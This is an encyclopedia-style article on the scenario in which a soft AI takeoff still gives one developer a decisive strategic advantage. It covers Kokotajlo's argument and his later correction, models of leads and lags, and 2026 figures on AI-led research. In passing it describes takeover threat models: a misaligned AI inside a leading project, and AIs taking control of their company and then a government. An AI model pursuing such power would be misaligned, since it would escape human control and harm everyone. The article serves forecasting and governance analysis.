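# Soft takeoff with a gradually widening lead for one AI developer

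## What the scenario claims and how a lead is measured

Soft takeoff with a gradually widening lead is a scenario for the transition to very powerful artificial intelligence. AI improves steadily over several years, with no sudden jump, and many developers contribute. One of them still pulls further ahead, until no rival or alliance of rivals can restrain it. The scenario combines smooth, widely shared progress with power concentrated in one developer, which many forecasters had thought incompatible.

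"Takeoff" is the usual name for the transition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord described it as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and what to call each length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set many of the terms, used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, put the current doubling time at about fifteen years, so even Christiano's slow case has the economy growing almost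 four times as fast as now, and then speeding up again.

A soft takeoff is continuous and takes years. It is close to Christiano's "slow takeoff" and falls under Bostrom's "moderate takeoff". It resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster, a slogan of Christiano's that *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from. A hard takeoff happens within days or even hours, typically because one system becomes good at improving itself.

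Speed and continuity are separate properties, though people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats continuity more as a measure of surprise, calling progress continuous if an observer could have extrapolated it from earlier trends. Progress can therefore be both fast and continuous. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it never rises much from one millimetre to the next. He was describing a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, which doesn't require any sudden jumps. In that forecast, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

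Bostrom's term for a large enough lead is decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the wording that Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The definition concerns only ability. As Kokotajlo pointed out in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the holder may be too cautious or too ethical to try, or may try and fail through bad luck. He worried about an AI inside the leading project that does not share its makers' aims, and did not expect a human group to seize the world. He thought that a project in control of its AI might hold the advantage but leave it unused, and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

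It is less clear how much outside help may count toward the advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) presented Bostrom's chapter to an online reading group. One participant offered Cortés and Pizarro as the model case, because each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and many local rebels were responsible for much of that success. Kokotajlo, who joined the thread years later, thought this was no objection, because an AI could find local rebels too.

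### Why smooth progress seems to keep rivals close

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Unless projects collaborated extensively beforehand, he expected one of them to go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage. This conclusion seems to depend on the speed of the takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued early on that a slow takeoff makes a "highly multipolar" outcome more likely, in which many AI systems or organisations have comparable power. They reasoned that a commercial developer would probably license out copies of its system, and that competitors would have time to develop competitive alternatives.

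Kokotajlo set out a fuller version of the inference in order to attack it. In that version, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project can hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as industry did, in many places at once, with knowledge passing between projects through trade and theft. The front-runner would always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and they could combine against it if it began to pull away. Christiano, commenting in KatjaGrace's reading group, argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be far more likely to have its assets confiscated by the state than to start taking other people's. He saw little reason to treat AI as an exception unless its capabilities changed rapidly.

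Most of the history of technology is on the side of this argument. Its weak point is what it does with time. The followers get extra years in a slow takeoff, but so does the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *the polarity problem draft*, made the point with a simple inequality. Suppose the first powerful AI system wants to disable the second before the second can defend itself. The first needs the takeoff time T plus an attack time A. The second starts later by a lag L, and then needs T plus a defence time D. The attack comes first if

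T + A < L + T + D.

The length of takeoff, T, appears on both sides and cancels, leaving A < L + D. The result is therefore the same whether takeoff lasts a week or five years. If the average lag is 60, the attack time 6 and the defence time 3, all in the same unit, the first system is almost certain to end up alone. If the average lag is 15 and the attack time 30, with the same defence time, its chance is about 0.3%.

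The takeoff time T drops out only because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both systems. Someone who expects a multipolar outcome can reasonably reply that latecomers would take off faster, because they copy and copying is quicker than discovery. But if copying is what keeps rivals close, smooth progress would not keep them close once the leader became hard to copy.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. Several of them receive huge investments, or governments nationalise them and fund them almost without limit. The rest of the world keeps innovating in public, and the leading companies use the results while keeping their own discoveries secret, a practice known as hoarding. Every project speeds up, and the leading project speeds up most. It never has to innovate faster than everyone else combined, because it can use its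 own discoveries as well as the public ones that all the projects share. Kokotajlo argued that a lead of months could be enough in these conditions, but later found a serious flaw in his reasoning.

### Who holds the lead

The leader in such a scenario may be a company, a state or an AI system, and writers switch freely between the three. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote of a "nation/project/AI". His historical evidence is about nations, his scenario is about companies, and his worry is mostly about the AI.

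A company leads when its best models, including any it has not released, are better than those of other companies. A company is small enough to keep secrets and coordinate its actions. Davidson, writing for Forethought, expected a company to be better than a country at refusing trades that would spread its technology. But a company has few factories and no army, and its government has strong reasons to intervene. Davidson thought it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company would outgrow the world economy.

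States have armies and the power to tax and to control exports, but their technology leaks because their own firms compete to sell abroad. A state can hold a lead that none of its companies holds. If two laboratories in one country are equally advanced and both are a year ahead of everyone overseas, the country has a lead but neither laboratory does. KatjaGrace similarly remarked that the United States could perhaps have used its atomic monopoly after 1945 to dominate the world, but that any small group inside the country would have found this hard. There is more agreement about states than the tone of the debate suggests. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

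When an AI system itself holds the lead, the lead is measured against other AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an AI's takeoff as over once it pursues its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The company that built such a system might be well ahead of its competitors by every commercial standard but have no control over what the system's lead is used for.

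One of the three can also gain control of another. Kokotajlo pictured AIs gaining control of the corporation that built or bought them, and the corporation then gaining control of the United States government through technologically enhanced lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than war. If that is possible, Christiano's concession about states covers more cases than he intended. Showing that the capture of a government is likely would still take a separate argument, and Kokotajlo only begins one when he remarks that small entities commonly gain control of large ones.

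### Gap, lag and catch-up time

In Kokotajlo's sketch, the leading project starts one year ahead of the second-best and is only six months ahead by the middle of the transition, although its rate of innovation has risen the most. Whether its lead has widened depends on the measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause agreement between two rival powers, separates three quantities that people usually treat as one when they talk about a lead.

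The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on some scale at a given moment. The scale may be an index or a count of the ideas that one project has and the other lacks. The gap has no natural unit, and it may look large as a difference but small as a ratio.

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. This is a backward-looking measure that outsiders can estimate from dates, at least for released models.

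Catch-up time is how much longer the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. Leaders do not usually stop, so nobody can observe it, and estimating it requires a theory of how the follower makes progress.

In Gan's main example, the follower has a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. Catching up takes longer than the lag because much of the follower's progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, and once the leader halts, there is less and less left to absorb. If the follower instead has as much computing power as the leader, with the same six-month lag, it catches up in 4.4 months. The same calendar lag can therefore correspond to quite different catch-up times, though these figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not evidence about actual developers.

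The measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose both powers agree to stop improving their AI, while chips and data centres continue to accumulate. The capability gap stays the same. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, because a follower that broke the agreement would have more computing power to catch up with. The calendar lag, taken literally, grows from 6 months to 30 over the same two years, because the leader passed the follower's level six months before the pause began and two more years have passed since then.

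Gan's capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and 3 for the second. A follower that stays six months behind is about 0.06 index points behind at the start and more than 0.5 points behind when the leader finishes.

### Two developers on the same path

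A small example shows why. Forethought used the following growth law for national economies, to ask whether one country could come to dominate world output, but the arithmetic applies equally to any quantity that feeds its own growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting level, t is time, and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate at any moment equals k times the current level, so a developer with twice the level grows at twice the percentage rate. In this example, k is 0.05, the leader starts at 2, and the follower starts at 1.

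| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 8.33 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 18.18 | 10 |

By time 9 the leader has gone from twice the follower's level to eleven times, yet the follower is still 10 units of time behind, as it was at the start. Taking reciprocals gives 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, so the reciprocal of each developer's level falls in a straight line at 0.05 per unit of time. The two lines start 0.5 apart (1 for the follower, 0.5 for the leader) and stay 0.5 apart. At 0.05 per unit, covering that distance takes 10 units, so the follower reaches each level 10 units after the leader did. Catch-up time is also 10, since nothing in this example passes from one developer to the other. The formula makes the leader's level infinite at t = 10, which is impossible for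 a real quantity, so the last rows should be read only as an illustration of runaway growth.

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the situation to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows all the way up, but the lead in time stays at three seconds.

The result also holds without runaway growth. If two developers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant and the difference widens, but the lag is again constant. More generally, if each developer's speed depends only on how far it has progressed, and in the same way for both, they follow the same path and keep a constant lag, however far apart they grow. A lead can therefore lengthen in time only if the developers follow different paths.

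Even a small difference in k changes the lag. If the follower's k is 0.04 instead of 0.05, the lag rises from 10 to 11 at t = 5 and to 11.8 at t = 9. If it is 0.06, so that the follower has the better growth law, the lag shrinks to 9 and then to 8.2, but the capability ratio still climbs from 2 to 2.8 at t = 5 and to 9.2 at t = 9. The follower is then catching up in time while falling further behind in capability, so one observer could honestly report that the race is tightening and another that it is nearly over.

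It is harder to say which of them has the better measure of power. A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model a bit janky. If power does depend on ideas, the follower can lose ground even when its lag in years stays constant.

### No event to react to

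After a sudden jump in capability, rivals and governments would know that the situation had changed and roughly when. Both are harder to tell in a soft takeoff, because the leader passes through every intermediate level and each step looks much like the one before.

During a slow takeoff, the public may be alarmed by AI without knowing that one developer is pulling ahead of the others, particularly if the leading companies disclose little and their best systems no longer appear in the published trends that people extrapolate from. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected concern about AI to spread widely through society during a slow takeoff, perhaps producing as much public support for safety work as there is for action on climate change. CeSIA's textbook chapter likewise treats predictable progress as comparatively easy to regulate. Both points are plausible, but they concern AI in general rather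 than one developer's lead.

Economic statistics would probably not reveal a soft takeoff in time. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part grows faster but starts small, so total output hardly moves until AI is close to transforming everything. For example, a sector that starts at 1 unit in an economy of 100 and doubles every year adds 1 unit in the first year and 16 in the fifth, although its own growth rate never changes. Alexander reports a related point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt transition than Christiano does, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Progress may look gradual in hindsight, once one knows which quantity to plot, but not to people living through it.

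The two-developer example suggests how little time a government might have to respond if it waits for a threshold. Suppose it decides to act when the leader reaches five times the follower's level, which happens at t = 7.5. The ratio reaches ten at about t = 8.9, so after 7.5 units of time with no reason to act, the government has about 1.4 units to respond before the ratio doubles. A government that tracked the calendar lag instead would have measured 10 every time.

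Even during an agreed pause, the time the follower needs to catch up can shrink. In Gan's model, the follower needs twelve months at the start of the pause, so inspectors who promise to detect any secret advance within a year offer adequate protection. Twelve months into the pause, the follower needs only 8.61 months. If a breach begins then and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the one-year standard, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

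## The argument that a lead of months could be enough, and its correction

In August 2019 Kokotajlo wrote that if AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The figure is a judgement based on an argument from historical analogy, not a calculation from his premises. He introduced that argument as one among many at best.

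The argument rests on four claims:

1. In the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years gives the same power.
3. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research does.
4. The pressure on AI projects to earn money will not speed up that much either, so the leader can afford to keep its discoveries to itself.

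### Thirty years ahead in the industrial era

Kokotajlo compared the military strength of countries using the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany was about 400 points above Poland in 1939, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15% chance of winning. He also thought that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have taken over the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.

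His main evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he meant that one ship of the new type could defeat all the old ones together. He also expected that planes fighting planes thirty years older would be limited only by the ammunition they could carry.

These examples show only that the newer machine wins the fight, not that its owner could conquer the world. Ships need coal, planes have to be rearmed, and neither can occupy a country. One commenter on the post recalled that a better design brought little lasting advantage in the battleship era, because every country with enough shipyards switched to the new type and the arms race started again. The rapid change in ship design that would have made a thirty-year lead so powerful also made such a lead very hard to get.

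Another commenter objected to the German example because the Germany of 1939 depended on the trade and supplies of its time. It went to war without large reserves of fuel or munitions, and until 1941 it bought goods from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have supplied. The industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else reorganised its economy in a year or two and then conquered the world. The commenter insisted that the fuel would not have lasted long enough to conquer even western Europe. Kokotajlo, who called himself an armchair general, conceded that this might be right.

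The objection weakens the example more than the claim. A country that actually pulled thirty years ahead would have built up suppliers along the way, instead of arriving from the future without them. But some of those suppliers would probably be in the countries it hoped to dominate, and their factories would be thirty years behind its own.

The same commenter offered the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of a roughly thirty-year gap. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet war, which ended in 1989, and the United States still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but was not sure what it implied for AI.

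Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, suggested a comparison that fits the claim better. If the United States of 1965 had appeared in the world just after the Second World War, it could have dictated terms, because it could have launched hundreds of nuclear missiles at enemy cities. The real United States of 1949 could not, because it had few bombs and probably could not have got enough of them through to the Soviet heartland, and the Soviet Union had just lost a huge share of its people and industry without giving up. So less than twenty years of progress was enough for an overwhelming advantage, but a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons was not. This broadly matches Kokotajlo's first claim, though the number of weapons mattered as much as advances in technology.

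The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, but Kokotajlo applied it to AI projects. One commenter pointed out that a project's budget of a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, while a country with an eighth of world output would have to double three times. Kokotajlo accepted that smaller actors need longer leads. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920 but was less sure about the world of 1970. He did not accept income as the measure, because he estimated that Cortés began with less than a hundred-thousandth of the income of the region he came to rule.

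One commenter raised a further problem with a lead held by a single company. An aircraft manufacturer sent back thirty years in time would lack the materials and components it normally buys from other firms, and its government would need time to turn its designs into an air force. The commenter still thought the argument held, because AI has more uses than most technologies and more of its progress comes from software. People who expect chips and factories to set the pace of progress have less reason to agree.

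### From thirty years to a few months

The second claim is a matter of proportion. Thirty years of progress takes 3 years at ten times the speed and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at a hundred times. Kokotajlo thought that a military advantage depends on how far the leader's technology is ahead of everyone else's, however little time it took to get there.

In support of the third claim, he argued that people would be much the same and would work in the same sorts of companies and governments, on much the same internet. He therefore expected leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more frequent than they were in 2019. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He was not very confident about any of this, since AI might make spying either easier or harder. The atomic example also favours his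 argument, because a bomb takes uranium and factories as well as plans, while an AI model is mostly a file. But a stolen file may not be enough. One commenter doubted that a slower team could learn in a few months to use stolen source code as skilfully as the team that wrote it.

Kokotajlo himself raised the case of England, which tried to hoard the inventions of the early Industrial Revolution. Its laws failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He answered that England had to guard an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI project has to guard one organisation for a few years at most.

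The fourth claim fared worse in discussion. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, and he saw no reason why a leading project could not live on its backers' money for five years. A commenter replied that if AI were speeding up growth that much, AI research would probably absorb at least a tenth of world output, and not even Google could pay for its share without earning money quickly. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. In so fast a boom, the people who could afford the leading project one year would be "paupers by comparison" with those funding AI research the next. He saw two ways around this problem. The leader could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, or a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget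 would grow with the economy.

Kokotajlo equated the six-month lead that remains midway through his sketch with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. But he had assumed a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, at which six months would correspond to 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### A leader with a tenth of the discoveries

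Kokotajlo used a toy model to show why the leader does not need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards each one. All projects have the same public ideas, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas overall.

Suppose there are 900 public ideas. The leader has hoarded another 100 and the runner-up 10, so the leader is 90 ahead. During the next year the rest of the world publishes 400 ideas, while the leader finds 50 and the runner-up 40, and both keep theirs secret. The leader now has 1,450 ideas and the runner-up 1,350. The lead has grown from 90 to 100, although the leader made only about a tenth of the year's discoveries. If ideas also help projects find more ideas, the gap grows even faster.

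Christiano thought the model left out trade. Companies use one another's private innovations by paying for them. A company that refuses to sell its own earns less, so it can buy fewer of others' innovations and less of the equipment it needs to use its ideas. He argued that projects that traded would move radically faster than a project that kept its technology in-house, even if all ideas were public, because everyone would still need physical capital. Kokotajlo replied that this holds in the long run, but that a project with patient backers could go without the income for several years. He also doubted that a company could ever take over the world by selling products, since one that became so successful would be nationalised, taxed or copied.

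The two also disagreed about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo attributed much of it to rare, talented people talking to one another, and such people can keep secrets. Christiano attributed most of it to computing power, energy, data and other software, and expected these to matter even more as AI became a larger part of the economy. He thought a project with more computing power than all its rivals combined would already account for a large share of world spending, so it would look more like a coalition of states than a project. Kokotajlo had meant only a project with more computing power than any single rival. Christiano replied that if size alone gave such a large advantage, it would take a gigantic market failure to keep investors from building something bigger.

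By this reasoning, he could concede that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, since it already has a large share of the world's resources and can buy or build what it needs, whereas a company has to get its resources from everybody else. He added that a major power would tend to pull ahead and win over shorter periods as progress accelerated, which nearly grants Kokotajlo's second claim for states.

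### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

None of the commenters found the mistake that Kokotajlo came to think was fatal. In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, by which he meant the time the follower would need to catch up.

The leader's 90 hoarded ideas put it three years ahead if the follower gains 30 ideas a year. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead. It would need a lead of 900 ideas to stay three years ahead.

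By the same arithmetic, the 2019 argument misused its second claim. A thirty-year lead at 30 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 300 ideas a year both amount to 900 ideas, so faster progress reduces the number of years the leader needs but not the number of ideas. Kokotajlo had let the required lead shrink from thirty years to three while assuming that the leader's actual lead would hold steady, but the same acceleration tends to shrink both. He concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

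How much this hurts the leader depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research. If every project keeps all its research private, the lead in time stays constant, as it does for the two identical cars on the motorway ramp. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that the leader would find perhaps 10% of its new ideas in-house and take the other 90% from public research. He compared public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration. The first car still gains a little distance on the second, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically because both cars are soon fast enough to cover the original gap in a fraction of the time.

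Kokotajlo gave no formula, but his assumptions imply one. Let s be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself. Public ideas add the same number to both projects, so only in-house discoveries widen the gap. If s stays constant and each project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has, then by the time the pace of progress has risen by a factor m,

lead in ideas = starting lead in ideas × mˢ

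lead in time ≈ starting lead in time × mˢ⁻¹

The table starts from a lead of 90 ideas, or three years at 30 ideas a year.

| Share found in-house | Ideas ahead at 10× pace | Years ahead at 10× pace | Ideas ahead at 100× pace | Years ahead at 100× pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 0.38 | 143 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 180 | 0.60 | 358 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 285 | 0.95 | 900 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 900 | 3 | 9,000 | 3 |

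A leader that finds a tenth of its ideas itself never comes near the 900 it needs. One that finds half of them itself reaches 900 when progress is a hundred times faster, and one that finds all of them itself reaches it when progress is ten times faster. With a starting lead of one year, as in Kokotajlo's 2019 sketch, even a leader that finds all its own ideas would need progress to speed up thirtyfold. The table leaves out leaks, theft and lost sales, all of which would hurt the leader, and it assumes that the follower is as good as the leader at turning old ideas into new ones.

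All of this assumes that the thirty-year rule represents a fixed number of ideas, which nobody has shown. Kokotajlo thought someone could probably build a better model by tying power to the lead in ideas. He said it would be a striking confirmation if the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

### What was left of the argument

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology and plausible in AI. But he withdrew the claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He had thought that the forces that lengthen a lead, such as hoarding and the leader's appeal to talent and investors, were if anything stronger than leaks and lost income. After the correction, those forces also had to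 outweigh the lead's automatic shrinking. He asked the forum where he had published the post to leave it out of its retrospective on the best writing of 2019.

He was somewhat uneasy about the correction. He thought history showed power becoming more concentrated and many sudden upsets, and he could imagine a twentieth century that ended with one man ruling the world. His new model seemed to make all this too unlikely. He thought one possible explanation was that even a takeoff of several years might be very unevenly spread. If one corporation was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began, that would probably be enough to give it a decisive advantage.

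In the table, however, a leader that finds 30% of its ideas in-house and starts three years ahead reaches only 358 of the 900 ideas, even at a hundred times the old pace. But 30% of the world's research can be a larger share of the research the leader can use. If its rivals keep half of the remaining 70% secret, the leader can use only 65% of all new research, and its own 30% makes up 46% of that. This brings it close to the 50% row, where the lead does become large enough. Kokotajlo's guess is therefore defensible if rivals also keep secrets, but much harder to defend if they publish.

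Some readers thought Kokotajlo had conceded too much. One argued that the core claim still held, since a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage and a better account of how leads last would at most change the time margins. Kokotajlo agreed that the claim in his title survived, but said that his argument for it did not. He said the argument that replaced it supported almost the opposite conclusion, that "a strong automatic force" makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that the takeoff is distributed among many projects. His reading seems fairer, because showing that a decisive advantage is still possible does little to support a 30% chance of one.

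Another commenter defended the third claim, arguing that if technology speeds up abruptly but leaking and spying, which are largely social activities, do not, the leader can hoard far more ideas than anyone could in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was not sure it would help enough. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

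A third defence of the argument was that progress might come in bursts. The easy discoveries for each new capability come first, so a developer that starts early on one may gain an overwhelming advantage in it while remaining ordinary elsewhere. Kokotajlo thought this was important but suspected that the bursts would average out if taking over the world requires many different capabilities.

He returned to the argument in 2025, in an exchange with Davidson about the Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If one country were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, foreign engineers would still take about as long as they do now to dissect and copy its products. Davidson saw no reason why copying would speed up less than invention, since copiers start with clues. Kokotajlo was imagining followers without superintelligent AI, while Davidson was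 imagining countries with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that a country with its own superintelligent workforce could copy almost 100 times faster. But he thought AI six months behind might not even match the best human researchers by then, going by *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped to write. Davidson granted that a six-month gap could be a very big advantage in those conditions, though he thought followers might catch up if AI software stopped improving rapidly while factories and robots still had years of growth ahead.

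Kokotajlo again converted the lead into historical time. Six months at 100 times the speed is like fifty years of military technology, and he thought a lead of twenty to forty years had arguably been enough for a small country to beat a large one. His own correction also applies here, because the lead stays at six months only if nearly all of the leader's progress happens in-house. If half of it came from public research, a six-month lead would shrink to about 18 days by the time progress was 100 times faster, which is equivalent to five years at the historical pace.

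## What makes a leader's advantage grow

If two developers follow the same growth path, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, however wide the gap in capability becomes. Its lead in time grows only if it moves through each level of capability faster than the follower later does. Several of the usual reasons for expecting a leader to pull away don't imply that it will do this, and others imply it only under certain conditions.

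### AI that speeds up AI research

The most common reason for a growing lead is that good AI helps to build better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems add to the AI research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems, which add to it again. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's existing compute (chips, data centres and electricity) could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

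Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with a number, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress slows when r is below 1, stays steady at 1 and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data and simple models.

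In a model of this kind, a follower that starts three months behind the leader stays three months behind. But by the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the leader has made about eighteen months of progress at the old pace in its last three months, so the capability gap has grown sixfold.

Many people in the field go further and claim that once AI does the research, any gap keeps growing and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects their statements under the name "dominance doctrine". One of its examples is a pitch deck from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Runaway growth implies a growing gap, but not that nobody can follow. A follower that stays a fixed time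 behind still reaches every level the leader has passed, unless the leader uses its advantage to stop it.

Automated research can still lengthen the lag, because it makes it easier to turn money into good ideas. A company that doubles its budget today can't easily double its supply of good ideas, because few people can come up with them. If AI can come up with them, more compute means more researchers. A developer with more compute then improves faster at every level of capability than its rivals do at that level, and even a small difference of this kind lengthens the lag.

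It also raises the share of the leader's ideas that come from inside the company. According to Kokotajlo's correction, that share determines how fast a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. But this helps the leader only if its models are used mainly for its own work. A rival that can rent the same model to write its own code gets much of the same benefit.

### What the 2026 figures measure

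Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company introduced the index behind this estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

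Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that developers have no standard method for measuring them and that using AI to assess AI work carries risks.

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, counts completed tasks. Its *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

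Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of that improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. People still came up with most of the important ideas. Researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its November successor, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

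METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides a third set of figures. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons had doubled every four months on the original tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on the new version.

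Tests of this kind may make the models look more capable than they are. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers give them. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, because real work is messier and seldom comes with an automatic check. METR's results partly support this. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Naam also thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing every month. That is less certain, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down.

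These are mostly companies' estimates of how they use AI, and they don't measure a lead over rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI count different things, and METR's time horizons track the best public models regardless of developer. Using AI more also doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that good benchmark scores may not turn into productivity once people have to fit AI into real work. They propose tracking, among other things, how much of a developer's research spending goes to capital instead of labour.

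### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR came closer to measuring speed when its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

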